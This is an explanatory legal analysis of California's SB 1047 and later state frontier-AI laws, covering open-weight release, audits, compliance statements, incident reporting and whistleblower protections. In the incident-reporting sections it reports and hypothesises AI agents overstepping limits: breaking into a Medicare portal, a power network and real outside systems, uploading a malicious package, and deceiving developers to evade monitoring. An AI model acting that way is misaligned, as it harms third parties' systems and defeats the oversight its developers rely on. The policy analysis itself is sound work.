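| Hosted service that lets customers fine-tune the model | Allowed if the filters still work on fine-tuned versions | Whether the tests covered what customers could do |
| Weights shared with ten hospitals under contract | Uncertain | Whether all ten can keep the weights from leaking |
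| Weights published for anyone | Probably barred | Whether attackers would have had the same help anyway, and how much the benefits count |

The hosted service is the easier of the two main cases. The tests give the developer good evidence that the ability is unlikely to lead to harm, and the developer can withdraw the model if that changes. Six weeks of failed attempts do not prove that nobody will ever succeed, but the bill did not require such proof. The developer would have had to keep watching for new attacks, because the ban would have continued to apply.

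With published weights, the developer's strongest evidence no longer counts for much. The filters are gone and anyone can remove the refusals for $500.

The developer could have argued that the stripped copy was not literally a derivative, because the fine-tuning cost so little. The release would probably still have been prohibited, because the ban also covered the original model.

The developer would have had a better argument if another company had already published an equally capable model. The exclusion for public information would not have helped, because it did not apply to information from other covered models. But the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explained that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway, a test that Calvin also relied on. If the attacker could have downloaded the first company's model, the second company's release may have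 made no material difference. The law would then have been hardest on the first company to publish a model at each new level of ability, though that company's decision to publish also matters most.

The developer could also have argued that the benefits of publishing the weights justified the risk. Suppose the hosted service creates a 1 in 1 million chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and publishing the weights raises this to 1 in 1,000. At $13 million per death, the expected loss rises from $130,000 to about $130 million. Most users could get most of the model's value from the hosted service, so publishing would have to add about $130 million in benefits beyond what hosting provides. A popular open model might well meet that requirement, since researchers and companies can do things with weights that they cannot do through a hosted service. If publishing raised the chance of an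 attack to 1 in 50, the extra benefit would have to be about $2.6 billion.

The bill would therefore probably have barred the developer from releasing the model with open weights. The developer would have had other options, such as training a version without the dangerous knowledge and publishing that instead, provided that the knowledge could not be restored cheaply.

### The exception for federal contracts

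Section 22603 would not have applied to products or services "to the extent that the requirements would strictly conflict" with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. This exemption covered the whole section, including the protocol, the audits and the ban on use.

For example, a federal biodefense laboratory might order a version of the model without refusals so that its scientists can study dangerous pathogens. If the contract required that version and the bill required the developer to keep the refusals, the contract would have prevailed on that point. If the contract did not address where the developer stored the weights, there would have been no conflict, and the cybersecurity duty would still have applied.

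The exception would not have covered other uses of the same model, so a developer that sold it to the public would have had to meet every requirement for that release, even if the federal government had already used the model. A more serious weakness is that a developer and a federal agency could have deliberately written a conflict into their contract. However, the agency would have had to agree, and the exception would have applied only to the extent of the conflict.

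The July draft had no such exception. Mowshowitz thought the exception probably only confirmed existing law. The bill also separately provided that it did not apply where federal law preempted it. But the exception may have gone somewhat further, since a contract with a federal agency does not automatically free a company from state law.

### Internal use and release under later laws

Later practice supports SB 1047's decision to cover internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes reviews as a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. OpenAI therefore treats the start of staff use as a separate decision that needs its own evidence, much as SB 1047 would have done. The main difference is that OpenAI's rule is voluntary, so the company can change it. The line between research and use may also fall in a different place. A researcher who uses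 a new model to help build another one might still be doing research in OpenAI's terms, but would have triggered SB 1047's duties.

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also cover how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively in-house. The developer must send summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to others.

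SB 53 does not ban the use or release of an unreasonably risky model, but it can have a similar effect because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a developer's framework rules out releasing a model above a certain level of risk, releasing one anyway violates the law. This restriction applies only if the developer chose to include such a limit in its framework.

New York came closest to reviving the ban. Under the version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025, a large developer could not have deployed a frontier model when the deployment itself carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendments removed that prohibition before it took effect. Illinois's law has no such ban either, so no state frontier AI law now in force, or due to start in January 2027, directly bars a developer from releasing a model because it is too dangerous.

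## Annual audits and signed statements of compliance

SB 1047 would have let developers write their own safety plans and assess their own models. But each year, an independent auditor would have examined whether the developer had complied, and a senior officer would have signed a statement of compliance for the Attorney General.

### What the auditor had to examine

The enrolled text of SB 1047 would have required every developer of a covered model to hire a third-party auditor each year, starting January 1, 2026. The developer would have had to give the auditor any unredacted materials the audit required. The audit would have covered all of section 22603, including cybersecurity, the shutdown capability, the safety and security protocol, testing and incident reporting. The whistleblower rules were in another section, but the protocol had to describe how the developer would comply with them,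 so an auditor could have checked that too.

The auditor's report had to include:

1. a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply;
2. any failures to comply that the auditor had found, and any recommendations for improvement;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
4. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

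Internal controls are the routines a company uses to catch its own mistakes. For example, a company might not let a product team launch a model until someone outside the team confirms that the required tests took place.

An auditor could quickly confirm that a developer had published its protocol, but would find it much harder to assess whether the developer took reasonable care or whether its model posed an unreasonable risk, since experts may disagree about both. The bill did not specify whether auditors had to form their own view of the risk or only check that the developer's view was based on proper tests.

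It is also unclear whether the "materials" available to the auditor included the model itself, which an auditor would need to repeat a test. Later proposals are more explicit about access. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic has proposed that outside evaluators get access to a developer's most capable models. A federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would give auditors access to a developer's personnel as well as its records.

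The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the Attorney General, who could have requested the full version. The bill allowed redactions for the same reasons as in the protocol, and the developer would have made them itself, even in passages that criticized it. It could probably have hidden the details of a weapons test, but not the fact that it had skipped one. The bill set no deadline for publication, so a developer could have delayed releasing an embarrassing report.

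### A year of audits before the rules

The bill required audits to follow "best practices for auditors" and regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency. It gave the agency until January 1, 2027 to issue those regulations, a year after the audits were to begin.

Until then, auditors would have had to rely on general professional standards. American accountants have standards for checking whether a company has complied with a set of requirements, and the International Organization for Standardization publishes guidelines for auditing management systems. Both cover how to plan an audit, collect evidence and avoid conflicts of interest, but not how to judge whether a developer has tested a model thoroughly enough for biological risks.

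The bill did not define "independent". A firm that had helped write a developer's protocol might have offered to audit it. Accounting standards generally prohibit auditors from reviewing their own work, but a firm of AI specialists could have argued that those standards did not apply to it.

In practice, the gap might have been shorter than a year, because the bill required developers to retain an auditor annually but did not specify when the auditor had to finish. A developer could have hired its first auditor in December 2026 and had most of the work done in 2027, under the new rules. To avoid those rules, it could instead have arranged its first audit for early 2026.

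The clause that required auditors to follow the agency's regulations mistakenly cited the subdivision on computing thresholds instead of the next one, on audits. A court would almost certainly have corrected the citation, because the subdivision on audits described its requirements as "binding" and referred back to the audit clause.

### How the drafts arrived at a yearly audit

| Text (2024) | Outside check | Start | Needed before release? |
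| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before June 20 | State accreditation for auditors, whom developers could choose to use | No date | No |
| June 20 | Certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor | 2028 | Yes |
| July 3 | Yearly independent audit, with nonbinding state guidance | 2028 | No |
| Enrolled text | Yearly independent audit, with binding state rules | 2026 | No |

Early drafts would have had the Frontier Model Division accredit auditors but would not have required developers to hire one. In June, amendments by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement that developers obtain an auditor's certificate and attach it to their yearly certification.

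The California Legislature's July 3 draft removed the certificate and the accreditation process, under which the division would have approved auditors for three years at a time. In August the Legislature moved the start date two years earlier and made the audit rules binding. It also required developers to publish redacted versions of their audit reports and protocols.

Without the certificate, no outsider would have had to examine a model before release. A developer could have released a model in January and hired an auditor in December, by which time millions of people might have used the model or a newer one might have replaced it. The auditor would also have had less leverage, because the developer could have published a critical report and promised to improve, rather than having to fix whatever the auditor objected to before selling the model.

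But the certificate would have created its own problems. If only two or three firms had been accredited, developers would have had to wait for them, and a mistaken refusal could have kept a safe model off the market. Auditors would also have been under intense pressure to approve models. The developer would have chosen and paid the auditor while losing money every week it waited, so a firm known for refusing certificates might have had few clients. An auditor who only writes a report faces less of this pressure, and a detailed report gives the public and the Attorney General more information than a certificate does.

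If the word "using" were read literally, the certificate requirement would also have been circular, because the auditor needed test results that the developer could not produce until it had the certificate.

The Legislature was probably right to drop the certificate, but it probably should have kept accreditation. Accreditation would have given auditors a reason to protect their reputation with the state as well as with their clients. The August rules could have restored some of this incentive by setting qualifications for auditors, though not before the first audits began.

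### The officer's statement

The statement of compliance came from the developer itself. The chief technology officer or a more senior officer had to sign it and send it to the Attorney General within 30 days of the model's first use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, and then every year. It had to include at least three things:

1. an assessment of the critical harms the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause or materially enable, and how severe they could be, with the outcome of the developer's assessment before first use;
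2. an assessment of the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms;
3. a description of how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, any supporting tests and contact details for any outsiders the officer had relied on.

The second item is unusual because it would have required a company to explain in writing how its safety plan might fail. A candid answer could help the state in a later lawsuit, so the company's lawyers would want a vague one. But a vague answer could also hurt the company, because a court deciding whether it had taken reasonable care would consider how rigorously it had investigated and documented its risks.

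The third item would have made it harder for an officer to sign without reading anything, because an officer who had seen only a two-page summary would have had to disclose that.

The July draft required the developer to attach its latest audit report to the yearly certification. The enrolled text dropped that requirement and did not coordinate the timing of the audit and the statement, so an officer could have signed the statement in October and received a critical audit report in November. The audit and the statement also applied in different situations.

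| Situation | First statement | Yearly statement | Yearly audit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the developer's own staff use the model | Yes | Only if this counts as commercial use | Yes |
| The developer sells access to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The developer has withdrawn a hosted model and no longer uses it | Already filed | No | Yes, read literally |
| The developer has stopped offering the model, but others still share its published weights | Already filed | Probably | Yes |

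The audit clause almost certainly contained an oversight. It applied to any "developer of a covered model" and had no end date, so a company that had deleted its only covered model would still have needed an auditor every year.

The bill exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records law when the Attorney General held them, but it did not exempt the statement of compliance. A journalist could therefore have requested the statement, which would have described what harm a model might do and how its safeguards might fail. The Attorney General might still have withheld it under a general exemption, such as the one for investigative files. The July draft would have required the Frontier Model Division to review developers' certifications each year and publish a summary of its findings, but the enrolled text did not assign this work to anyone.

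### The dispute over perjury

Until August, the bill would have required developers to submit their certifications under penalty of perjury, which is punishable in California by two to four years in prison. Critics warned that developers could go to jail for honest mistakes. According to Brookings, the startup accelerator Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers risked jail just for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Another critic said the Frontier Model Division would have "police powers" to jail people for AI research.

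As Brookings explained, a person commits perjury only by willfully stating that something is true while knowing that it is false. Wiener replied to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that "good faith mistakes are not perjury", and neither are wrong predictions about a model or harms that result from it. An officer who truthfully certified that the company had completed its weapons tests would not have committed perjury if a terrorist later used the model in a way the tests missed. The officer would have committed perjury if the company had never run the tests and the officer knew it.

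The critics still had a point, because California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement they know to be false. An honest belief is generally a defense, but a careful officer would have added "to the best of my knowledge" to any claim that the company had met every requirement, and would have listed any doubts.

An officer who knew of a small lapse would have been in a more awkward position. If the company had promised 40 hours of expert testing in its protocol and the experts did 38, it would not have fully complied. The bill required a certification "of compliance" and did not specify what to do in this case. Disclosing the lapse would have been sensible, and perjury applies only to false statements that matter, but the officer might have wanted clearer protection.

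Brookings also reported a concern that an ambitious prosecutor could use the perjury provision against developers. It noted that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even less often, because intent is hard to prove. It added that criminal liability might be appropriate for intentional lies, given the size of the harms involved. Federal law set a precedent in finance by making it a crime for chief executives and chief financial officers to knowingly certify false financial reports.

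The August amendments removed the penalty of perjury and renamed the certifications "statements of compliance". Calvin said that the amended bill created no new criminal liability and that existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies applied. Brookings described the remaining liability as civil and thought the change might make little difference.

Some criminal risk may also have remained. California already makes it a felony to knowingly offer a false "instrument" for filing in a public office. Lawyers could have disputed whether a compliance statement is an instrument, but an officer who deliberately lied might still have been prosecuted. The amendment mostly removed a threat that honest officers had little reason to fear, and it took an effective talking point away from opponents.

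### The audit in Illinois

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits. According to the California committee, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both states.

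Illinois became the first state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The table compares the Illinois audit with SB 1047's, using Morrison Foerster's summary of the Illinois law and the California committee's account.

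| | SB 1047 | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs an audit | Developers of covered models | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| What the auditor checks | All the duties in section 22603 | The law's framework requirements, including whether the developer follows its own framework |
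| Auditor's qualifications | Left to best practices and later regulations | Demonstrated competence in frontier model safety |
| Independence | Left to best practices and later regulations | No financial interest in each other, and no payment that depends on the result |
| Failures to report | Any the auditor identifies | Material deviations |
| Account of the auditor's methods | Not required | Required |
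| Publication | Redacted report, with no deadline | Summary and redacted report within 30 days of receipt |

The Illinois rules are better designed in several ways. They settle basic questions about the auditor's independence in the law, and readers can learn how the auditor reached its conclusions. The auditor can also ignore trivial lapses such as the two missing hours of testing, which SB 1047's auditor would have had to list.

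SB 1047's audits would have covered more than the Illinois audits. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. A company with a weak framework could receive a good report from such an audit by following that framework faithfully. Under SB 1047, the auditor would also have had to assess whether the protocol was good enough to meet the duty of reasonable care, which is a more useful question but one that auditors are less prepared to answer.

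### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered auditors may not conduct covered audits, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes as assessments of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

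CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the law's rules on independence. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if they have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

Frontier developers in California still have no general duty to undergo an independent safety audit, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now have audits. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require anyone to hire them, and the sponsors of SB 813 described its safety standards as voluntary. The two laws do supply much of what SB 1047's audit would have lacked in its first year.

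The shortage of auditors is a serious objection to SB 1047's timetable. In a letter about AB 1405, CalChamber and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complex audits. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but the California committee largely accepted their description. It concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct audits and what standards auditors must apply.

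Some firms already audit AI systems, including BABL AI, whose chief executive helped found the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. But experience with ordinary business software does not qualify someone to judge a test for biological weapons risk. Accounting firms know how to examine internal controls, and evaluation organizations such as METR know how to test frontier models, so a good SB 1047 audit would probably have needed people from both. There is no public count of how many such teams could be ready by 2028, let alone how many would have been ready in 2026.

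A legal requirement would have created some of the missing supply of auditors, since few people train for work that no one is hiring them to do. The first SB 1047 audits could have usefully checked whether developers had kept their records, run the promised tests and given responsible staff enough authority, but they would probably have been much less reliable as evidence of whether a model was safe.

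Anthropic's position has changed since 2024, when it argued that third-party testing should develop gradually through trials. The California committee reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic also proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so they would not depend on the companies they review. SB 1047 provided no such funding, and its auditors would have worked for the developers they audited.

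## Reporting incidents within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers

SB 1047 would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the Attorney General within 72 hours, because a yearly audit would come too late to help the state respond to a stolen model or a failed safeguard. It would also have protected employees who went to the state themselves, because often nobody outside the company would have known about an incident.

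### What counted as a safety incident

The California Legislature's enrolled text defined a safety incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm, such as mass casualties, in one of four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Route | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A covered model or derivative acts on its own, other than at a user's request | An agent told to tidy a database finds passwords there and uses them to enter a power company's network |
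| Theft, misuse, accidental release or escape of the weights, or unauthorized access to them | An employee sells the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon |
| Critical failure of technical or administrative controls | The filter that blocks questions about weapons is off for nine hours |
| Unauthorized use to cause or materially enable a critical harm | A customer gets around the filter and obtains help with a weapon |

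The risk condition excluded trivial events. For example, an agent that renames a file without being asked is acting "other than at the request of a user", but it does not make a disaster more likely.

The condition also made reporting depend on what the developer knew about its model. If tests have shown that a model can help novices make a biological weapon, its theft plainly increases the risk. If they have shown that it cannot cause or enable any critical harm, the developer does not have to report the theft. The duty is less clear when a model is stolen during training, before the developer has tested it. A court could infer the danger from results for similar models, but the developer could argue that such an inference does not demonstrate an increased risk. If training had used only 7×10^25 operations by the time of the theft, the developer could also argue that the stolen model was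 not yet a covered model.

The definition was also ambiguous about whether one of the four routes had to have actually happened. It referred to an incident that increases the risk of a critical harm "occurring by means of" one of them. If a guard loses the keys to a data center, the risk of a harm by means of theft increases, although nobody has stolen anything. The lost keys could therefore count as an incident, unless the definition required an actual theft. It probably did, because earlier drafts listed the four routes as the incidents themselves.

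The bill's list of reportable incidents did not include a critical harm that had already happened. Such a harm would usually, but not always, have resulted from one of the four kinds of incident on the list. Suppose a chemical plant let a covered model run its valves, and the model made a fatal error. If the developer had authorized the use, nobody had stolen the weights, and the model was doing what the operator asked, the developer would have had to decide whether the error was a "critical failure" of controls, a phrase the bill did not define.

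### When the 72 hours started

The 72-hour period began when the developer learned of the incident or, if earlier, when it learned "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred, so it could not delay reporting until it was certain.

Suppose a company has already found that its model can help with weapons. On Monday at 9 a.m., a monitoring program flags a large transfer from a server that holds the model's weights. On Tuesday at noon, an engineer confirms that the data went to an unknown outside address. On Thursday at 3 p.m., investigators confirm that the transfer contained the complete weights. The 72 hours probably began on Tuesday, so the report would be due by noon on Friday. A company that counted from Thursday and reported on Sunday afternoon would probably have broken the rule. Monday's alert alone would not have started the 72 hours if most such alerts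 have innocent explanations.

The bill did not specify whose knowledge counted as the developer's. Courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company, so the engineer's discovery should have started the clock even if no executive heard about it until Friday. It is less clear whether the clock would have started if an automated monitor had correctly flagged a theft but nobody had read the alert.

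The reporting duty did not require developers to monitor for incidents, so a developer that never looked for them might have learned of none. However, a developer that did no monitoring would have struggled to show that its cybersecurity was reasonable.

The deadline was also slightly looser than in the first draft. The California Legislature's February text required a report "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and within 72 hours at most. By June only the 72-hour limit remained, so a developer that was certain within an hour that its model had been stolen could have waited nearly three days to report it, even if the model could help attack a power grid.

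### What the bill left out

The bill did not specify what an incident report had to contain. A developer could arguably have complied with a one-sentence email stating that an incident had occurred. It would not have had to name the model, describe the cause, explain what it was doing about the problem or send an update when it learned more. The Attorney General could have asked for these details, but in an emergency it would have helped to receive them within the first three days, as part of the report.

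SB 1047 had no rule on publishing incident reports. Like statements of compliance, the reports had no specific exemption from California's public records law, so a journalist could have requested one. Releasing a report could have been dangerous if it described a security hole that the developer had not yet closed. But the Attorney General would have had no duty to publish anything, so the public might never have learned about incidents that could be disclosed without this risk.

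SB 1047 would not have required developers to report near misses. If a developer had locked hackers out when they were one password away from a model's weights, the risk of critical harm would not have risen, so the developer would not have had to report the attack. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others, because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. Similar reports from AI developers could have helped state officials notice that several companies had nearly had their weights stolen in the same way, and warn others.

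The Attorney General would have received the incident reports and could also have sued the developers who filed them, which gave developers one reason to say little. Earlier drafts of the bill sent the reports to the Frontier Model Division instead. This would have only partly separated reporting from enforcement, because the division also had to advise the Attorney General on possible violations.

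### How the definition changed

| Text (2024) | Risk condition | Recipient | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 7 | None | Frontier Model Division, in the manner it prescribed | Division publishes anonymized reports |
| April 16 | First route only | Same | Same |
| June 20 | All four routes | Frontier Model Division, in any form | Same |
| Enrolled text | All four routes | Attorney General, in any form | No rule |

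In the bill's February version, the first kind of reportable incident was a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The second was any theft of a covered model's weights or unauthorized access to them, even if the model was harmless. A developer would therefore have had to file a report if an employee opened a weights file without authorization, even out of curiosity.

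The April 16 draft began to narrow the definition of a reportable incident. A model's unrequested behavior counted only if it materially increased the risk of someone or something using a hazardous capability. Theft of the weights no longer counted if the developer had determined that the model was exempt from most of the bill. In June, the Assembly privacy committee abolished that exemption and applied the single risk condition to all four types of incident.

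That change clearly improved the first two routes, but it made the third and fourth harder to use as an early warning. Under the February version, a developer would have had to report the failure of a control that limited access to a dangerous ability. From June, it would have had to report the failure only if it concluded that the failure had demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster, which a company under pressure might be slow to do.

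The California Legislature's July draft required developers to report incidents affecting derivatives they controlled, but its definition of an incident still mentioned only covered models. The enrolled text added derivatives to every type of incident in the definition.

### Two incidents from 2026

One event after the veto shows how the definition might have worked. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

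It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have covered the model, because OpenAI does not generally publish its training compute and outsiders cannot tell whether this model passed 10^26 operations. If it did, the first route would apply, provided no user had asked the agent to enter the portal. Asking the agent for figures would not necessarily count as asking it to break in to get them.

The risk condition is harder to apply. A breach with minor effects did not itself make mass casualties or $500 million of damage much more likely. However, it may have shown that the agent would break into systems without permission, and the next system might have been a hospital's. OpenAI could have argued that the breach only revealed an existing risk, while the bill required an incident that "increases" the risk. The Attorney General could have answered that people can judge risk only from what they know,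 and that the breach made a disaster look more likely. The bill's wording slightly favors OpenAI.

If the breach did qualify, the 72 hours would have run from when OpenAI had enough facts to believe that an incident had occurred, so the dates of June and September alone do not show whether a report would have been late. If its staff had those facts in June, the report would have been due within three days, but if they first found the breach in old logs in September, the three days would have started then. The report would have gone to California's Attorney General. The bill did not require developers to notify the owner of a system their model had entered, so it would not have addressed Australia's main complaint.

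The second example is a group of four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July 30 and September 9, 2026, and examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests that they had been told were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

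SB 1047 might have covered some of these incidents but not others. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but the outside estimates discussed earlier are consistent with Mythos having used more.

For a covered model, the third route fits better than the first. Anthropic could have argued that the attacks were at a user's request, because the testers had asked the models to attack something, even though nobody had meant the targets to be real. But the barrier between the test and the internet was a technical control, and it failed. The malicious package is the most likely to have increased risk, because other people's computers could have installed it. How much the risk rose would depend on what the package could do, how many people downloaded it and how quickly someone removed it. A break-in that only exposed one company's files would probably not have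 met the legal test.

Each incident would have had its own 72-hour deadline, counted from when Anthropic's staff had good reason to think that the target was real and that the other conditions were met. The dates on which Anthropic disclosed the incidents do not show when that was. If one misconfiguration caused several break-ins, a careful developer who found the first should have searched for the others, but the 72 hours for each would not have started until someone found it.

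### Incident reports under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

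1. unauthorized access to, or changes to or copying of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

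Three of the four types of incident require actual harm. The committee listed this requirement among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The difference from SB 1047 is largest for stolen model weights.

| Event | Reportable under SB 1047? | Reportable under SB 53? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign hackers copy a model that can help make a biological weapon; nobody is hurt yet | Yes | No |
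| The developer blocks an attempt to copy the weights | No | No |
| An agent escapes control and injures one person | Only if this increases the risk of critical harm | Yes |
| In ordinary use, an agent deceives its developer to switch off monitoring | If this increases the risk of critical harm | If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

SB 1047 has the better rule for the first event, because a theft should be acted on before anyone uses the stolen model. For the third event, SB 53's rule is better because it doesn't require the developer to work out what one injury implies about a possible catastrophe.

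SB 53 was in force during the 2026 events, but on the published facts neither seems to fit its definition. Neither is known to have killed or injured anyone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in its four incidents. The Medicare breach would fit the fourth category only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and had shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

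SB 53 fills most of the gaps in how SB 1047 handled incident reports. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers may amend their reports, and the public can also submit reports. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and governor an anonymized yearly summary. The Legislature exempted developers' incident reports from the public records law.

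The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. It listed nearly the same four kinds of incident and set the same 72-hour deadline, but it also expressly covered known cases of critical harm. For other events, it required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" rather than an actual increase in risk. That wording would have made the Medicare breach easier to classify, because a breach with minor effects can still be strong evidence about what an agent may do next.

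New York's 2026 amendments adopted SB 53's term "critical safety incident" but kept the 72-hour deadline. The amended New York act should therefore cover much the same events as SB 53 but give developers about a fifth of the time to report them.

### What employees could tell the state

Under SB 1047, the developer would have decided whether an incident had increased the risk enough to report, and employees who disagreed would have needed a safe way to say so. The Assembly privacy committee began its June 2024 analysis with "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter on this subject that current and former OpenAI employees had released that month. In it, they argued that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

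Under Section 22607, developers of covered models and their contractors could not have stopped employees from giving certain information to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces workplace law. They could not have used an employment contract to silence employees, or tried to enforce one that did. They also could not have retaliated against an employee for such a disclosure. A court could have granted a harmed employee temporary relief while the case continued.

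The employee needed reasonable cause to believe one of two things, the first being that the developer had violated section 22603, which contained nearly all its safety duties. Failing to report an incident violated that section, so an engineer who knew of an unreported theft could have relied on this ground. This ground added little to existing law, since California's Labor Code already protects employees who report violations of the law to the government.

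The second was that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer had broken no law and the model was not a covered model. If a company trained a model with 8×10^25 operations and an employee found that it could help make a biological weapon, the company would have had no duties concerning that model, but the employee could still have gone to the Attorney General. This was the most valuable part of the section because it partly made up for the weakness of a compute threshold.

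The whistleblower protections would have applied only to developers of covered models and their contractors. If all of a company's models stayed below the thresholds for coverage, its employees would have had no protection under this section, however dangerous those models were.

The bill's whistleblower section also did not cover disclosures to journalists, federal agencies or Congress, though other laws might have. It did not mention former employees, so someone who had resigned and signed a confidentiality agreement when they left would have had to persuade a court that "employee" included them. Several signers of the open letter were in roughly that position.

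The bill's definition of "employee" included corporate officers, contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors. The advisors had to be involved with assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical harm. A comma in the July draft made it fairly clear that this condition applied only to advisors. The enrolled text dropped the comma, so a developer could have argued that the condition also applied to contractors. That reading would have excluded, for example, a contract electrician who noticed an unlocked server room.

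The Attorney General or Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, or given it to the governor, if doing so served the public interest. The August amendments required them to remove confidential information, and anything likely to endanger public safety, before publishing it. The bill had no similar rule for developers' incident reports.

### The anonymous internal channel

Developers would also have had to give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They would have had to update the person who made the disclosure at least once a month on the investigation and the company's response. A company might have used a numbered online mailbox to send updates to someone it could not identify. The bill would also have required developers to keep the disclosures and their responses for seven years and share them at least quarterly with officers and directors whom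 the complaint did not implicate.

The company's internal channel covered violations of section 22603 or any other law, false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol, and failure to disclose known risks to employees. An employee needed only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than the reasonable cause required for going to the state. But the list omitted models that were dangerous without breaking any law. An employee worried about such a model had a protected right to tell the Attorney General but no clear right to use the internal channel. Few companies would have refused such a report, since the employee could have gone to the state instead.

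The whistleblower protections grew over several drafts. In February the bill protected only disclosures to the Attorney General about a developer's violations and had no internal reporting channel. By April 16 it included the channel, the monthly updates, and coverage of contractors and advisors. The July draft added the Labor Commissioner and the protection for reporting dangerous models.

The July draft also required every contractor and subcontractor to run its own anonymous channel and notify its workers of their rights. In August the Legislature removed both requirements. Calvin explained that contractors' workers could use the developer's channel instead. The enrolled text gave those workers the same anonymity and protection against retaliation as the developer's staff.

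That change was mostly sensible, because a consulting firm with four employees cannot offer much anonymity and the developer is better placed to fix a problem with its model. But a worker who complains about the firm is then complaining to its client. The firm could lose its contract, which gives it a reason to look for the source. Workers might also not have known about the channel, because their own employer no longer had to tell them. The developer still had to notify employees working on covered models, and the notice had to cover the right of contractors' workers to use its channel, but the bill did not make clear whether those workers had to receive it. The developer could meet the duty with a permanent workplace notice, along with notices to new and remote staff, or with a yearly written notice. In the July version, the written notice had to go out every six months.

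SB 53 protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have. Its special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Amendments removed contractors, according to the committee's analysis. An engineer on a product team who happens to discover a dangerous ability would have to rely on general employment law. Only large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel. But SB 53 protects disclosures to more recipients, including federal authorities and managers within the company. It also protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has not broken the law.

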